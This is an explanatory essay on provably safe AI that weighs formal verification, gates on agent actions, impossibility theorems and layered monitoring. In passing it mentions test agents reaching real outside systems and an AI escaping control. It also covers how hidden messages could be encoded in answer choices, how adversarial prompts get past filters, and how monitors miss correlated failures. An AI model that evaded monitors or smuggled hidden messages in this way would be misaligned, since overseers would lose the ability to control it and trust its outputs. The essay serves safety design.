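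The tank example is a partial answer to this, since its model was rough and its guarantee had no time limit. Ammann adds that short-lived guarantees can also be useful. An operator could deploy a system for a week at a time and shut it down unless the verifier approves another week. She also describes a design with two controllers, in which the verifier must show only that a simple backup could still take over. For the tank, the backup is to switch the heater off. With *e* = 0.5, the AI system could then run the heater in any way, as long as the temperature was below 47.5°C at the start of each heated minute.

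Omohundro's main reply to Dickson is that the world's roughly five million bridges rarely fall down because engineers follow precise design rules and know when those rules apply. He argues that an AI system that designs bridges could prove in Lean that each design follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without having to trust an expert.

Such a proof would be useful, but it would show only that the design follows the rules. Another participant in the debate objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could search for a structure that satisfies every rule and still fails. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would not withstand powerful adversaries, and he wants stricter ones that would. Nobody has written them, so the success of existing bridges is weak evidence in the case he cares about most.

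He then cited a real collapse, that of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which killed six people in 2024 after a container ship lost power and struck it. A critic asked how one would prove that a ship will not lose power. The proof is trivial but worthless in a circuit diagram, where the power source never fails, and impossible in a model of the ship's basic physics. Engineers would have to choose a level of detail in between, and whatever they leave out may cause an accident or give an attacker an opening. Omohundro accepted that nobody can prevent every physical failure and said that the aim is to put accurate bounds on how often they occur. This brings his position somewhat closer to Dickson's, because the failure rates of real generators come from observation.

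The two sides also argued about whether known physics is complete enough. Omohundro holds that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. His opponent replied that nobody can use those theories to calculate how a bridge or a body behaves, so engineers rely on approximations that vary by problem. A third participant, who had worked on molecular simulations, agreed with Omohundro about the physics but thought his opponent was probably right about formal verification. This seems the fairest view, because an engineer who wants to prove that a tank is safe needs a reliable rule about tanks, which a complete theory of particles doesn't provide.

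Some guarantees need a much smaller world model than others. One critic who favours proofs about software pointed out that developers can often prove that nothing will make their program misbehave, since they know its code. Proving that the program will never harm other systems is far harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the other side of the world, and proving that this can't happen would require a description of every such server. Similarly, the airline can prove that its agent never cancels a flown trip, but not that the agent's messages will never cause trouble elsewhere.

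### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds's central objection applies even where a world model can be built. He argues that proving a system safe relative to the model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people put that effort into threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why they think it will or won't happen.

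Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal world model at least makes them explicit, so people can inspect them. She also proposes a program that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches the system to a safer mode if they diverge. Critics ask why a guaranteed system would need such a monitor.

Whether the move helps depends on what the engineer has to check afterwards. For the tank, she replaces a vague question about an AI system's behaviour with a number, *e*, that she can measure. For a virus, she would replace one unanswered question in biology with many others. Hatfield-Dodds's challenge was to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that would block dangerous outcomes without blocking a respected scientist's research.

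An assumption can also be simple, written down and wrong. In 2026, some evaluators ran security tests on AI agents that they believed had no internet access. The agents did have access, and some of them reached real systems outside the test. Suppose the evaluators had first proved that no agent could affect an outside system. Their world model would have left out the internet connection, so the proof would have been easy and valid, and it would not have revealed the mistake. The model would have failed Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement to cover every relevant effect, but the verifier can't detect such an omission. A short test, such as trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment before each run, probably could have detected the connection.

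Computer hardware is a subtler case. A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stores in it. Omohundro himself points to Rowhammer, an attack that reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the rows next to them. An attacker can use this to change data that the program never touched. The assumption, which had seemed to be a fact about how computers work, became false as manufacturers packed memory cells more tightly.

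Even the specification can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, a commenter with experience in cryptography recalls that researchers in that field often proved a scheme secure and later found a mistake in the proof or in the definition of "secure". This was still happening after decades of work on definitions much simpler than "safe". Omohundro replies that the first steps are modest, such as tamper-proof hardware, and that harder definitions can come later.

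### Language and human psychology

Hatfield-Dodds also accuses the programme's advocates of changing the subject. He says they discuss closed, well-understood settings when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but switch to current and near-future AI, most of which works in natural language, when arguing that guarantees are urgent. He adds that different people often make the two arguments.

Ammann largely accepts the limit. She doesn't think guaranteed safe AI is a promising way to build a safe chatbot, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what safe means. She recommends it for settings that scientists understand well and where individual human choices matter little or average out, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Each application would be narrow, but a good method for producing them could be used in many fields.

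A second question is harder for her, because she also says the programme is meant for AI systems that may be too dangerous for people to deal with directly, partly because they can model and exploit human psychology. A critic with doctoral research in program synthesis asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it. The critic suspected that the plan amounts to either not building such systems or using them only for tasks with a provably correct and unique answer, and asked what share of economically valuable work those tasks make up.

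Part of Ammann's answer is to restrict what the system can communicate. If the system must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can either give that solution or give none. It can therefore send at most one bit of information of its own choosing, which leaves no room for manipulation or hidden messages and requires no model of human psychology.

But few tasks have only one correct answer. Ammann would relax the rule where necessary and limit the number of answers the system can choose from. If 1,000 answers are acceptable, each choice can carry about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A hundred such choices can carry about 1,000 bits, enough for a hidden message of 125 characters. A reply to an airline customer has far more than 1,000 acceptable wordings, so the airline can't use this method for conversation. It could use the method to find the cheapest route between two cities, if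 the specification includes a rule for breaking ties.

These restrictions also have a commercial cost. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to use powerful AI as a tool that accepts exact problems and returns proven solutions. Hatfield-Dodds expects such tools to lose out to ordinary machine learning on the tasks that machine learning does best. He also thinks the arrangement is unstable, because anyone can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and feeding the answer to a robot. Omohundro agrees that the conversion is easy, so he wants gatekeepers on the equipment an agent would need. Nearly all of that equipment would need them, since an agent would use whatever had none.

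### A bet on a lock

The critics' most practical complaint is that they have seen papers but few working systems. Hatfield-Dodds has called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", a product that its makers announce but never deliver. A defender replied that the main papers were less than two years old and that nobody had promised large projects by then. Ammann points to similar methods already used in aviation and railways. Those uses are good evidence for formal methods in fields with mature engineering rules, but they don't involve an AI system trying to get around the proof.

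Goldhaber and Omohundro had listed 14 projects that could demonstrate the approach. One was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that no one would try, or that the result would fail, and Goldhaber accepted. *Provably Safe AI* records the terms in its comments:

| Term | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Stakes | $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds against $1,000 from Goldhaber |
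| End of 2026 | Hatfield-Dodds wins if there is no formally verified design for an unpickable lock, or if fewer than three matching locks exist |
| End of 2027 | Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one has succeeded |
| Unclear result | Each gives half of his stake to a charity they agree on |
| Design | At least 1,000 different keys must be possible, and people trying to pick the lock may study the plans |
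| Arbiter | A moderator of the forum where they made the bet, who expected to defer to a vote of its team |

A lock is a good test because it is a small, closed physical system with an obvious adversary. It also raises the specification problem. Commenters asked whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, would count as a pick. Omohundro's preferred design would avoid the question by physically separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so nothing an attacker can reach reveals the right pattern.

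Goldhaber has since put his chance of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. At these stakes, his side of the bet breaks even at a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, ignoring a draw. He has not conceded, since he is unsure how much AI might speed up the work, but the first deadline is the end of 2026. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built a lock, that will be little evidence of whether a provably unpickable lock is possible. But it will support his complaint about missing demonstrations, since the programme's supporters chose this project as a concrete example.

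### What ARIA changed

The largest test of the programme is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds and Dalrymple led for almost three years. Its budget is about £60 million, according to Ammann's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The original plan dates from early 2024. Ammann writes in the second version, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original aimed to demonstrate that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business- and safety-critical fields.

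ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated team for the second phase of the machine-learning work the programme needed, but it stopped the selection. In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that he had already thought it more likely than not that no team would succeed, because he had come to expect many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help. When the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, he quickly agreed.

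According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has expanded its work on tools, which it calls a mathematical assurance toolkit, and will demonstrate them in cybersecurity. ARIA presents this as a response to the rapid progress of AI. Ammann's profile describes the toolkit as still in development and intended to let large groups of AI agents produce verified software, microelectronics and control systems for physical equipment. ARIA (2026) reported in April that Dalrymple had become a technical adviser and Ammann had taken over as director. By August, the agency had an open call for proposals, which it reviews quarterly. It expects to fund a few projects and may make no awards in a given round.

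Dickson also predicted that AI would not help much with formal verification until it was too late. For software, these changes suggest he was wrong. Tegmark reports that the success rate of AI systems on one verification task rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI systems wrote a program together with its proof, they succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean. The proofs of Signal and the port of CompCert came later and were far larger. Dickson's deeper doubt was whether AI could write trustworthy models of bodies or cities, and none of these results show that it can.

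The turn to cybersecurity fits that evidence, because in software much of the world model is code that engineers can read. It also brings the programme closer to what its critics had thought feasible. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one part of a portfolio, but says that fixing the world's insecure software, though it would be great, isn't really an AI safety agenda. Ammann disagrees. She had argued before the turn that securing critical software would protect against both hostile people and AI systems that escape control. Others replied to Hatfield-Dodds that AI companies need such security to keep their models from being stolen.

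Dalrymple himself seems to have moved further. Web Directions' *Alignment with Awakening*, an undated summary of a talk or interview, describes his shift from formal verification towards coalitions of AI systems that recognise shared moral truths, and reports that he no longer thinks global coordination on safe AI use is plausible. That political judgement leaves open whether a gatekeeper with a good world model would work.

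## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics of provable safety not only doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model, but also cite theorems from logic and computer science as evidence that nobody can prove an AI system safe at all. The classical theorems are beyond dispute, but they rule out less than people often suppose, and some recent papers that build on them make claims that their proofs don't support.

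### Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a procedure, D. A programmer could then write a program G that reads the text of any program and uses D to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If D's output is "stops", G runs forever, and if it is "runs forever", G stops. When G is given its own text, D's output about G is wrong either way.

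Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

The proof uses a reduction, which shows that solving one problem would also solve another. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program has the property "never deletes the airline's bookings". To find out whether a program p stops, an engineer could write a program q that runs p in isolation, where it can't touch the bookings, and then deletes the bookings. Since q deletes the bookings exactly when p stops, checking q would determine whether p stops. The checker could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can solve, so no such checker can exist.

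The theorem rules out a checker that correctly decides safety for every program. A checker can still prove many programs safe and many others unsafe, as long as it sometimes returns "don't know" or never finishes. The theorem also doesn't identify a particular program that is beyond proof. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program whose safety nobody can currently settle. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, is true, so a proof of the conjecture would also prove the program safe.

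Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could run a program until it stops or repeats an earlier state. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰, which could be far too many to run through. A time limit on the program helps more, because the checker can stop at the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case, since a program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

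### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the same reduction but replaces the operation that deletes bookings with one that harms humans. It concludes that containing a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than any human, is impossible. The press covered the paper widely after a journal published it, and some reports presented it as showing that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences.

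*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

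Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this point. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, so proving it safe would mean proving every program safe. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program by hand, but people have reasons for choosing the ones they carry out. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

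The reply is right about the theorem, but its suggestion about design is harder to apply to coding agents, whose job is to write and run new programs. Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion also depends on a strict definition, under which a system is containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A control that also blocks harmless actions doesn't meet this definition, although it may be perfectly safe.

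### An agent with three permitted actions

Suppose the airline launches an enquiries agent behind a gate that permits three actions. The airline wants to prove that the agent never changes a reservation, whatever its language model does. Each output of the model falls into one of four cases:

1. The model requests a reservation lookup. The function reads the record and writes nothing to it.
2. The model sends the customer a message. The function writes only to the chat.
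3. The model transfers the customer to a member of staff. The function adds her to a queue.
4. The model produces anything else. The gate returns an error and runs nothing.

No case changes a reservation, so no sequence of cases does either. The engineer has to verify the gate and three short functions, and confirm that the agent has no other route to the database.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this proof, even if the model could be any program. It may be impossible to determine whether an arbitrary model will ever output a cancellation request, but a system with this gate never carries out a cancellation, whichever model it contains. Among systems built this way, the property is trivial in the theorem's sense because they all have it.

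The gate also blocks cancellations that customers are entitled to, so it isn't containment under the strict definition. The proof doesn't cover the content of the messages, which could still be wrong or manipulative.

### Vassilev's theorem on guardrails

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its scientists, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. (A prompt is the text a user gives the model.) Vassilev set out the argument in the preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the journal version in May 2026.

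Vassilev begins with an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its owner's policy blocks an infinite set of prompts. A "checker" accepts a statement about these prompts only if the statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. Vassilev's theorem is that every checker fails to accept at least one true statement about these prompts.

The proof uses a true statement of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. In 1974, Gregory Chaitin showed that a fixed proof system can't prove, for any specific string, that its complexity is above a certain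 level.

For example, suppose a program searches all possible proofs for one showing that some string has a complexity above 1,000,000 bits, then outputs that string. Its search code might take 10,000 bits, and the number 1,000,000 another 20. If the proof system proves only true statements, it can't contain such a proof, because this 10,020-bit program would then output a string that no program of up to 1,000,000 bits can output, which is a contradiction.

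Chaitin's theorem is sound, but it concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether the prompt is harmful or a filter will catch it. The prompt in Vassilev's proof is, by definition, one that the policy already blocks, so the proof doesn't support his conclusion that every policy will let some adversarial prompts through. For example, a filter that accepts only 50 approved questions, word for word, is finite and lets no harmful prompt through. The conclusion needs a further premise, such as that users can write freely.

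A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table could in principle list the right decision for each one. But Vassilev points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all.

His other argument is more convincing, though it is not a theorem. Human language is ambiguous, and people can express a harmful request in practically unlimited ways, so a finite set of rules will miss some of them. He cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. This is good evidence about filters that have to interpret free text.

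Neither argument clearly applies to a gate on tool calls. Vassilev counts approval workflows, safety interlocks and policy engines as guardrails, but he also says his results apply to systems containing undesirable information that must be protected from extraction through prompts. The airline's departure check instead blocks an action. The call `cancel_reservation(R1)` has only one meaning, and the check depends on R1's status in the database. A customer might word a prompt so that the model requests the cancellation, but the gate would still refuse it. Ambiguity returns when a tool accepts free text, such as the body of an email, because the gate then has to judge what the text means.

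According to NIST, Vassilev recommends that testers constantly search for prompts that break the system, that developers keep updating the guardrails against what the testers find, and that operators plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. He notes that the proof gives attackers no method for constructing an attack. His recommendations are sensible for any language filter, with or without the theorem. A gate can also enforce some of them, for example with a daily cap on the vouchers an agent may issue.

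### A result from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Vassilev's work as an inspiration and applies Chaitin's theorem to individual decisions by an AI system. He encodes the input, output and policy as one string, x. He assumes a sound proof system whose proofs a program can list. He also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths n, at least a fixed fraction of all strings of length n comply with the policy.

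Hasan proves that, for any large enough n, the system can't prove a statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is above n". This is correct, but Chaitin's theorem already implies that the system can't prove the second half of the statement, so proving that x complies may still be easy.

Hasan then states, as a corollary, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases whose complexity is above a given bound, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the policy is that a car must stay below 50 km/h, and x contains a camera image, the chosen speed and the policy. If the image is random noise, x has very high complexity, but a verifier can still certify every compliant case by ignoring the image and checking the speed. The example satisfies Hasan's assumptions, because the image can be anything.

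He recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. But he defines certification as the existence of a proof that the verifier accepts, so if the corollary were true, some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach. A better reason for the recommendation is that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

### The claim that verifiably safe general AI is impossible

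Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the broadest claim, that no AI system can be both truly general and provably safe over time. His two main premises are that general AI must be Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation, and that it must be able to rewrite itself without restriction.

For systems that don't change, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Rice's theorem and on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which shows that no procedure can list every logical statement that is true of all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. But an airline needs a proof only for the system it runs, and he concedes that an exhaustive search can in principle settle the question for one fixed finite system, though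 it may take far too long.

For systems that rewrite themselves, he applies Rice's theorem to the property "safety survives the next update". Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide this for every program. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing. This goes too far, as a small example shows:

- A program is safe if it outputs an even number for every input.
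- Each update adds 2 to every output. The exception is a program that outputs 0 when its input is 0. After an update, that program outputs 1 for every input, which is unsafe.
- The first version outputs 2 for every input.

Later versions output 4, 6, 8 and so on. The program's behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that every version is safe. The example meets the conditions of the theorem, since the same update rule makes some other safe programs unsafe. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but this particular program can still be proved safe.

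Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can fool any verifier that judges it by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs, which is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. But he treats every practical verifier as if it worked this way. A verifier that analyses the code can cover infinitely many inputs without running the code on any of them, as in the proof about the three actions.

He also argues that an adequate supervisor for a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. That may be true of a supervisor that has to predict everything the system will do, but the airline's gate can block the model's next request without predicting it.

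Much of the remaining disagreement concerns the word "general". Gumbau Mezquita calls a system narrow once its behaviour stops changing. A model that outperformed every human scientist would therefore count as narrow if its developers kept it fixed between releases. His theorems leave open whether someone could prove each release safe. He acknowledges that the theorems don't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that whether a particular system ever fails is an empirical question.

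### Designing systems that can be verified

The defenders respond that systems should be designed so that they can be verified. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose assembling AI systems from already proven operations, with a guarantee that every computation stops. This guarantee removes the halting problem but doesn't by itself make a system safe, since a program that deletes every booking also stops.

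Pérez-Acle describes more precisely what a gatekeeper can achieve when an agent submits programs to run. It doesn't need to classify every program correctly. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it is obliged to allow and none that it must refuse. Programs outside the list may be perfectly safe, and losing them is the price of the guarantee. Several existing methods accept a price of this kind:

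| Method | Restriction | Price |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier, for programs that extend an operating system's kernel | It admits only programs it can prove safe | It rejects some safe programs |
| Gas limit on the Ethereum blockchain | Every transaction has a computation budget | Longer computations can't finish |
| Proof-carrying code | Each program must come with a valid proof | Safe programs without a proof can't run |
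| Gate on an agent's actions | Only actions that fit the rules can run | The agent loses other useful actions |

Pérez-Acle shows that if programs may compute anything and run for as long as they like, every sound rulebook fails to certify some safe program of about the rulebook's own length. That program searches for the rulebook's certificate that the program is safe, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't certify the program, because the program would then find the certificate and perform the action. The program therefore never performs the action, so it is safe.

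Such programs may be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. In a simulation of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Eight-step runs missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but 128-step runs missed none at any length. Random programs are a poor guide to what an AI system trying to get past the gate would write.

A crude rule can reject many safe systems even without an adversary. Pérez-Acle also tested a rule that admits a small model machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Better rules would admit more safe machines but take more work to write and verify.

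The choice of requirement also affects whether a rulebook must leave some compliant programs uncertified. No rulebook can certify in advance every program that never performs a forbidden action, but one can certify every program that calls an audit function before writing any data, because a short run is enough to show the call. The airline can enforce a "never" requirement without certifying the program by using a gate that blocks the forbidden action while the program runs.

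A designer can restrict what a system does to the world without restricting what it computes. Alfonseca and colleagues are therefore only partly right that restrictions like these would make a superintelligence useless for the hardest problems, such as epidemics and climate change. The airline could let its enquiries agent write and run any Python program on an isolated machine with a time limit, without invalidating the proof that no reservation changes. An AI system could search for a vaccine in the same way. Someone would then have to decide whether to give the vaccine to people, and the proof about the isolated machine would not help with that decision.

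## Combining logical checks with other monitoring

The airline's gate can block a refund on a flown trip, but it depends on the flight database and can't judge the agent's messages. Because of limits like these, many people on both sides of the debate about proof want logical checks to complement other safeguards. Hatfield-Dodds would use formal tools to extend current practice, and Ammann wants them used alongside other methods. Vassilev expects some attacks to get past any set of guardrails, so he recommends constant testing and plans for recovery.

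In November 2026, Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, made a similar case to business customers. In a comparison with a car, reported in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*, he wrote that nobody relies on the emergency brake as their main protection, because the ordinary brakes, steering and suspension keep drivers safe on every trip. He wants agents to have no more permissions than the person operating them, and developers to stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously. In TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026), he adds that a model will go through any gap in its boundaries, as water gets into a basement through a crack.

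AWS sells security tools, so Garman has a commercial interest in giving this advice, but engineers in other fields have followed the same principle, called defence in depth, for decades. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes the US nuclear regulator's aim that no single layer, "no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

For the airline, the layers might divide the work like this:

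| Layer | What it handles | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Gate in code | Flown trips, ownership, a daily cap on vouchers | Correct rules and a correct database |
| Learned monitor | Pressure selling, false promises, odd patterns of requests | New harm resembling the harm it learned from |
| Human review | Alarms and unclear claims | Time and attention |
| Assumption monitor | Differences between the database and the airport's departure records | A second source of data |
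| Incident response | Refunds already paid, rules that need repair | Good records and somebody on duty |

Code should enforce whatever the airline can state exactly, while learned monitors and people cover the requirements that are hard to state formally. A monitor can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends this as an additional layer but warns that it may be fragile, because changes in training could make the reasoning less informative.

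### What a gate does to a monitor's alarms

Suppose the airline's agent attempts 100,000 actions in a month, of which 100 are harmful. A learned monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A staff member reviews each flagged action and stops it if it is harmful.

The monitor alone catches 90 harmful actions and misses 10. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless actions, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms (about 8%) are real. Reviewers have to look at about 12 alarms for each harmful action they find.

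Now the airline adds a gate that blocks 70 of the 100 harmful actions before the monitor sees them. The monitor catches 27 of the remaining 30 and misses 3. The gate doesn't block any harmless actions, so the 999 false alarms remain, and the share of alarms that are real falls to about 3%. Reviewers now have to check 38 alarms, on average, to find one harmful action.

The airline can also reduce the false alarms by using logic to clear actions as well as block them. Suppose 80,000 of the actions are lookups of the customer's own reservation, and the engineer has proved that these change nothing and reveal nothing to anyone else. If the monitor skips them and all the harmful actions are among the other 20,000, false alarms fall to 199.

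| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| Gate, then monitor | 3 | 999 | 3% |
| Gate, then monitor, skipping cleared lookups | 3 | 199 | 12% |

The fall from 10 misses to 3 assumes that the monitor is as good at catching the 30 harmful actions that the gate lets through as it is at catching all 100. It may well be worse, because engineers write rules for harms that are easy to describe, and the same harms may be easy for a learned monitor to recognise. If all 10 of the monitor's misses were among those 30 actions, the gate would prevent none of them and would only save the reviewers from handling 70 cases that they would have caught anyway. The airline should therefore measure the monitor on the actions that reach it after the gate, since its average over all harmful actions could be misleading.

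Adding a gate can also change which monitor setting is best. Suppose a missed harmful action costs the airline $500 and a false alarm costs $5 of staff time. The airline could make the monitor less sensitive, so that it catches only 80% of harmful actions but flags just 0.2% of harmless ones. Without the gate, the original setting is cheaper, at about $10,000 a month compared with $11,000. With the gate, the less sensitive setting is cheaper, at about $4,000 compared with $6,500. An airline that adds a gate without adjusting its monitor could be paying mostly for false alarms.

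### Why layers have to fail differently

The usual picture of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the risk depends on whether the protections fail together. A single technique that fails 1% of the time gives a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time give a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, the same as using only one of them.

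Real layers usually fall between these extremes. Take two layers that each miss 5% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause that defeats both:

1. The shared cause defeats both layers in 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%, of cases.
2. Each layer also misses about 4.5% for reasons of its own. Both do so in 0.045 × 0.045, or about 0.2%, of cases.
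3. Together they miss about 0.7%, nearly three times the independent figure.

A third layer with the same weakness would lower the total to about 0.5%, and adding more layers would not lower it further. The same assumption removes most of the benefit in Dung and Mai's example. If a tenth of the failures had a cause common to all ten techniques, all ten would fail together about 1% of the time, no better than the single technique.

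One event can also disable layers that look separate. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms that fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up made two others ineffective, leaving only one effective. Garman's car has a similar weakness, since the ordinary brakes and the emergency brake both depend on the tyres' grip, so neither works well on ice.

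Layers can fail together even if they share no components, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose nine in ten harmful actions are easy to recognise and each layer misses only 1% of them, while the remaining tenth are hard and each layer misses 41%. Each layer misses 5% of harmful actions overall, and both miss the same action about 1.7% of the time. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use this idea to explain experiments in which separately developed versions of a program did not fail independently. When one version fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too. They add that a second version can still improve reliability considerably, although it is hard to know by how much.

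This is a particular problem for a company that uses one language model to monitor another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on many pairs of models, which found that more capable models made more correlated errors. Models acting as judges also favoured models that resembled them. If the airline builds its monitor on the same model as its agent, a message that causes an error in the agent may cause one in the monitor too. A gate in ordinary code has different weaknesses because it doesn't interpret the message. It loses some of this advantage if the same language model translated the policy into the gate's rules.

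Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe, mostly through training and design, and tentatively concluded that many of them can fail in the same ways. They say researchers should often prioritise a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others. This is a good argument for logical checks even if a learned monitor would catch more harm overall.

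Miss rates measured on ordinary harm are less useful against an adversary, who can reuse any wording that gets past both the agent and the monitor. Two learned layers that each miss 5% of ordinary harm may both miss all of the adversary's attempts. Omohundro and others who want proof at the centre of AI safety can fairly object that "many layers" sounds safer than it is when the attacker is capable and all the layers are statistical.

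### A simple check beside a complex system

Littlewood and Rushby found that multiplying probabilities is justified when a complex system, which will fail sometimes, is paired with one so simple that it may never fail. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of them were correct. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so an assessor might reasonably believe that it has no design faults.

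Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that it will have no critical failures, however long it runs. A proof is good evidence of perfection but does not guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong.

The argument carries over to the airline, with the agent as the complex system and the gate as the simple one:

1. A refund on a flown trip goes through only if the agent attempts it and the gate fails to block it.
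2. A perfect gate always blocks it, so the gate must have a flaw.
3. To be cautious, assume that a flawed gate never blocks anything.
4. A flaw somewhere in the gate doesn't make the agent any more likely to go wrong on today's request. The rate of bad refunds is therefore at most F × P, where F is the rate at which the agent attempts them and P is the probability that the gate has a flaw.

The last step works here because whether the gate is perfect doesn't vary from request to request, so it isn't linked to the other layer's failure on a particular request. The step would not work with two ordinary layers, because a failure of one suggests that the request is difficult for both.

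The two systems may still share equipment, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term, M, for failures due to shared mechanisms. The bound becomes M + F × P. Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden refund in 1 of every 100 requests, and the engineer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her gate has a flaw, a figure Littlewood and Rushby consider plausible for a simple, formally verified monitor. The product F × P is 1 bad refund per 100,000 requests. But the agent and the gate both read the flight's status from the database. If a wrong status leads to a bad refund in 1 of every 10,000 requests, M is 10 per 100,000 and the bound is 11 per 100,000. A flawless proof of the gate would lower the bound only to 10, so the engineer would do better to work on the database.

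P is also a degree of belief rather than a failure rate, because the actual gate either has a flaw or doesn't. For a customer whose wording always fools the agent, F is close to one, so the bound is roughly M plus 1 in 1,000. She might also ask for her refund just after take-off, before the database records the departure, which would raise M. The bound still holds, but the agent's good record no longer lowers it.

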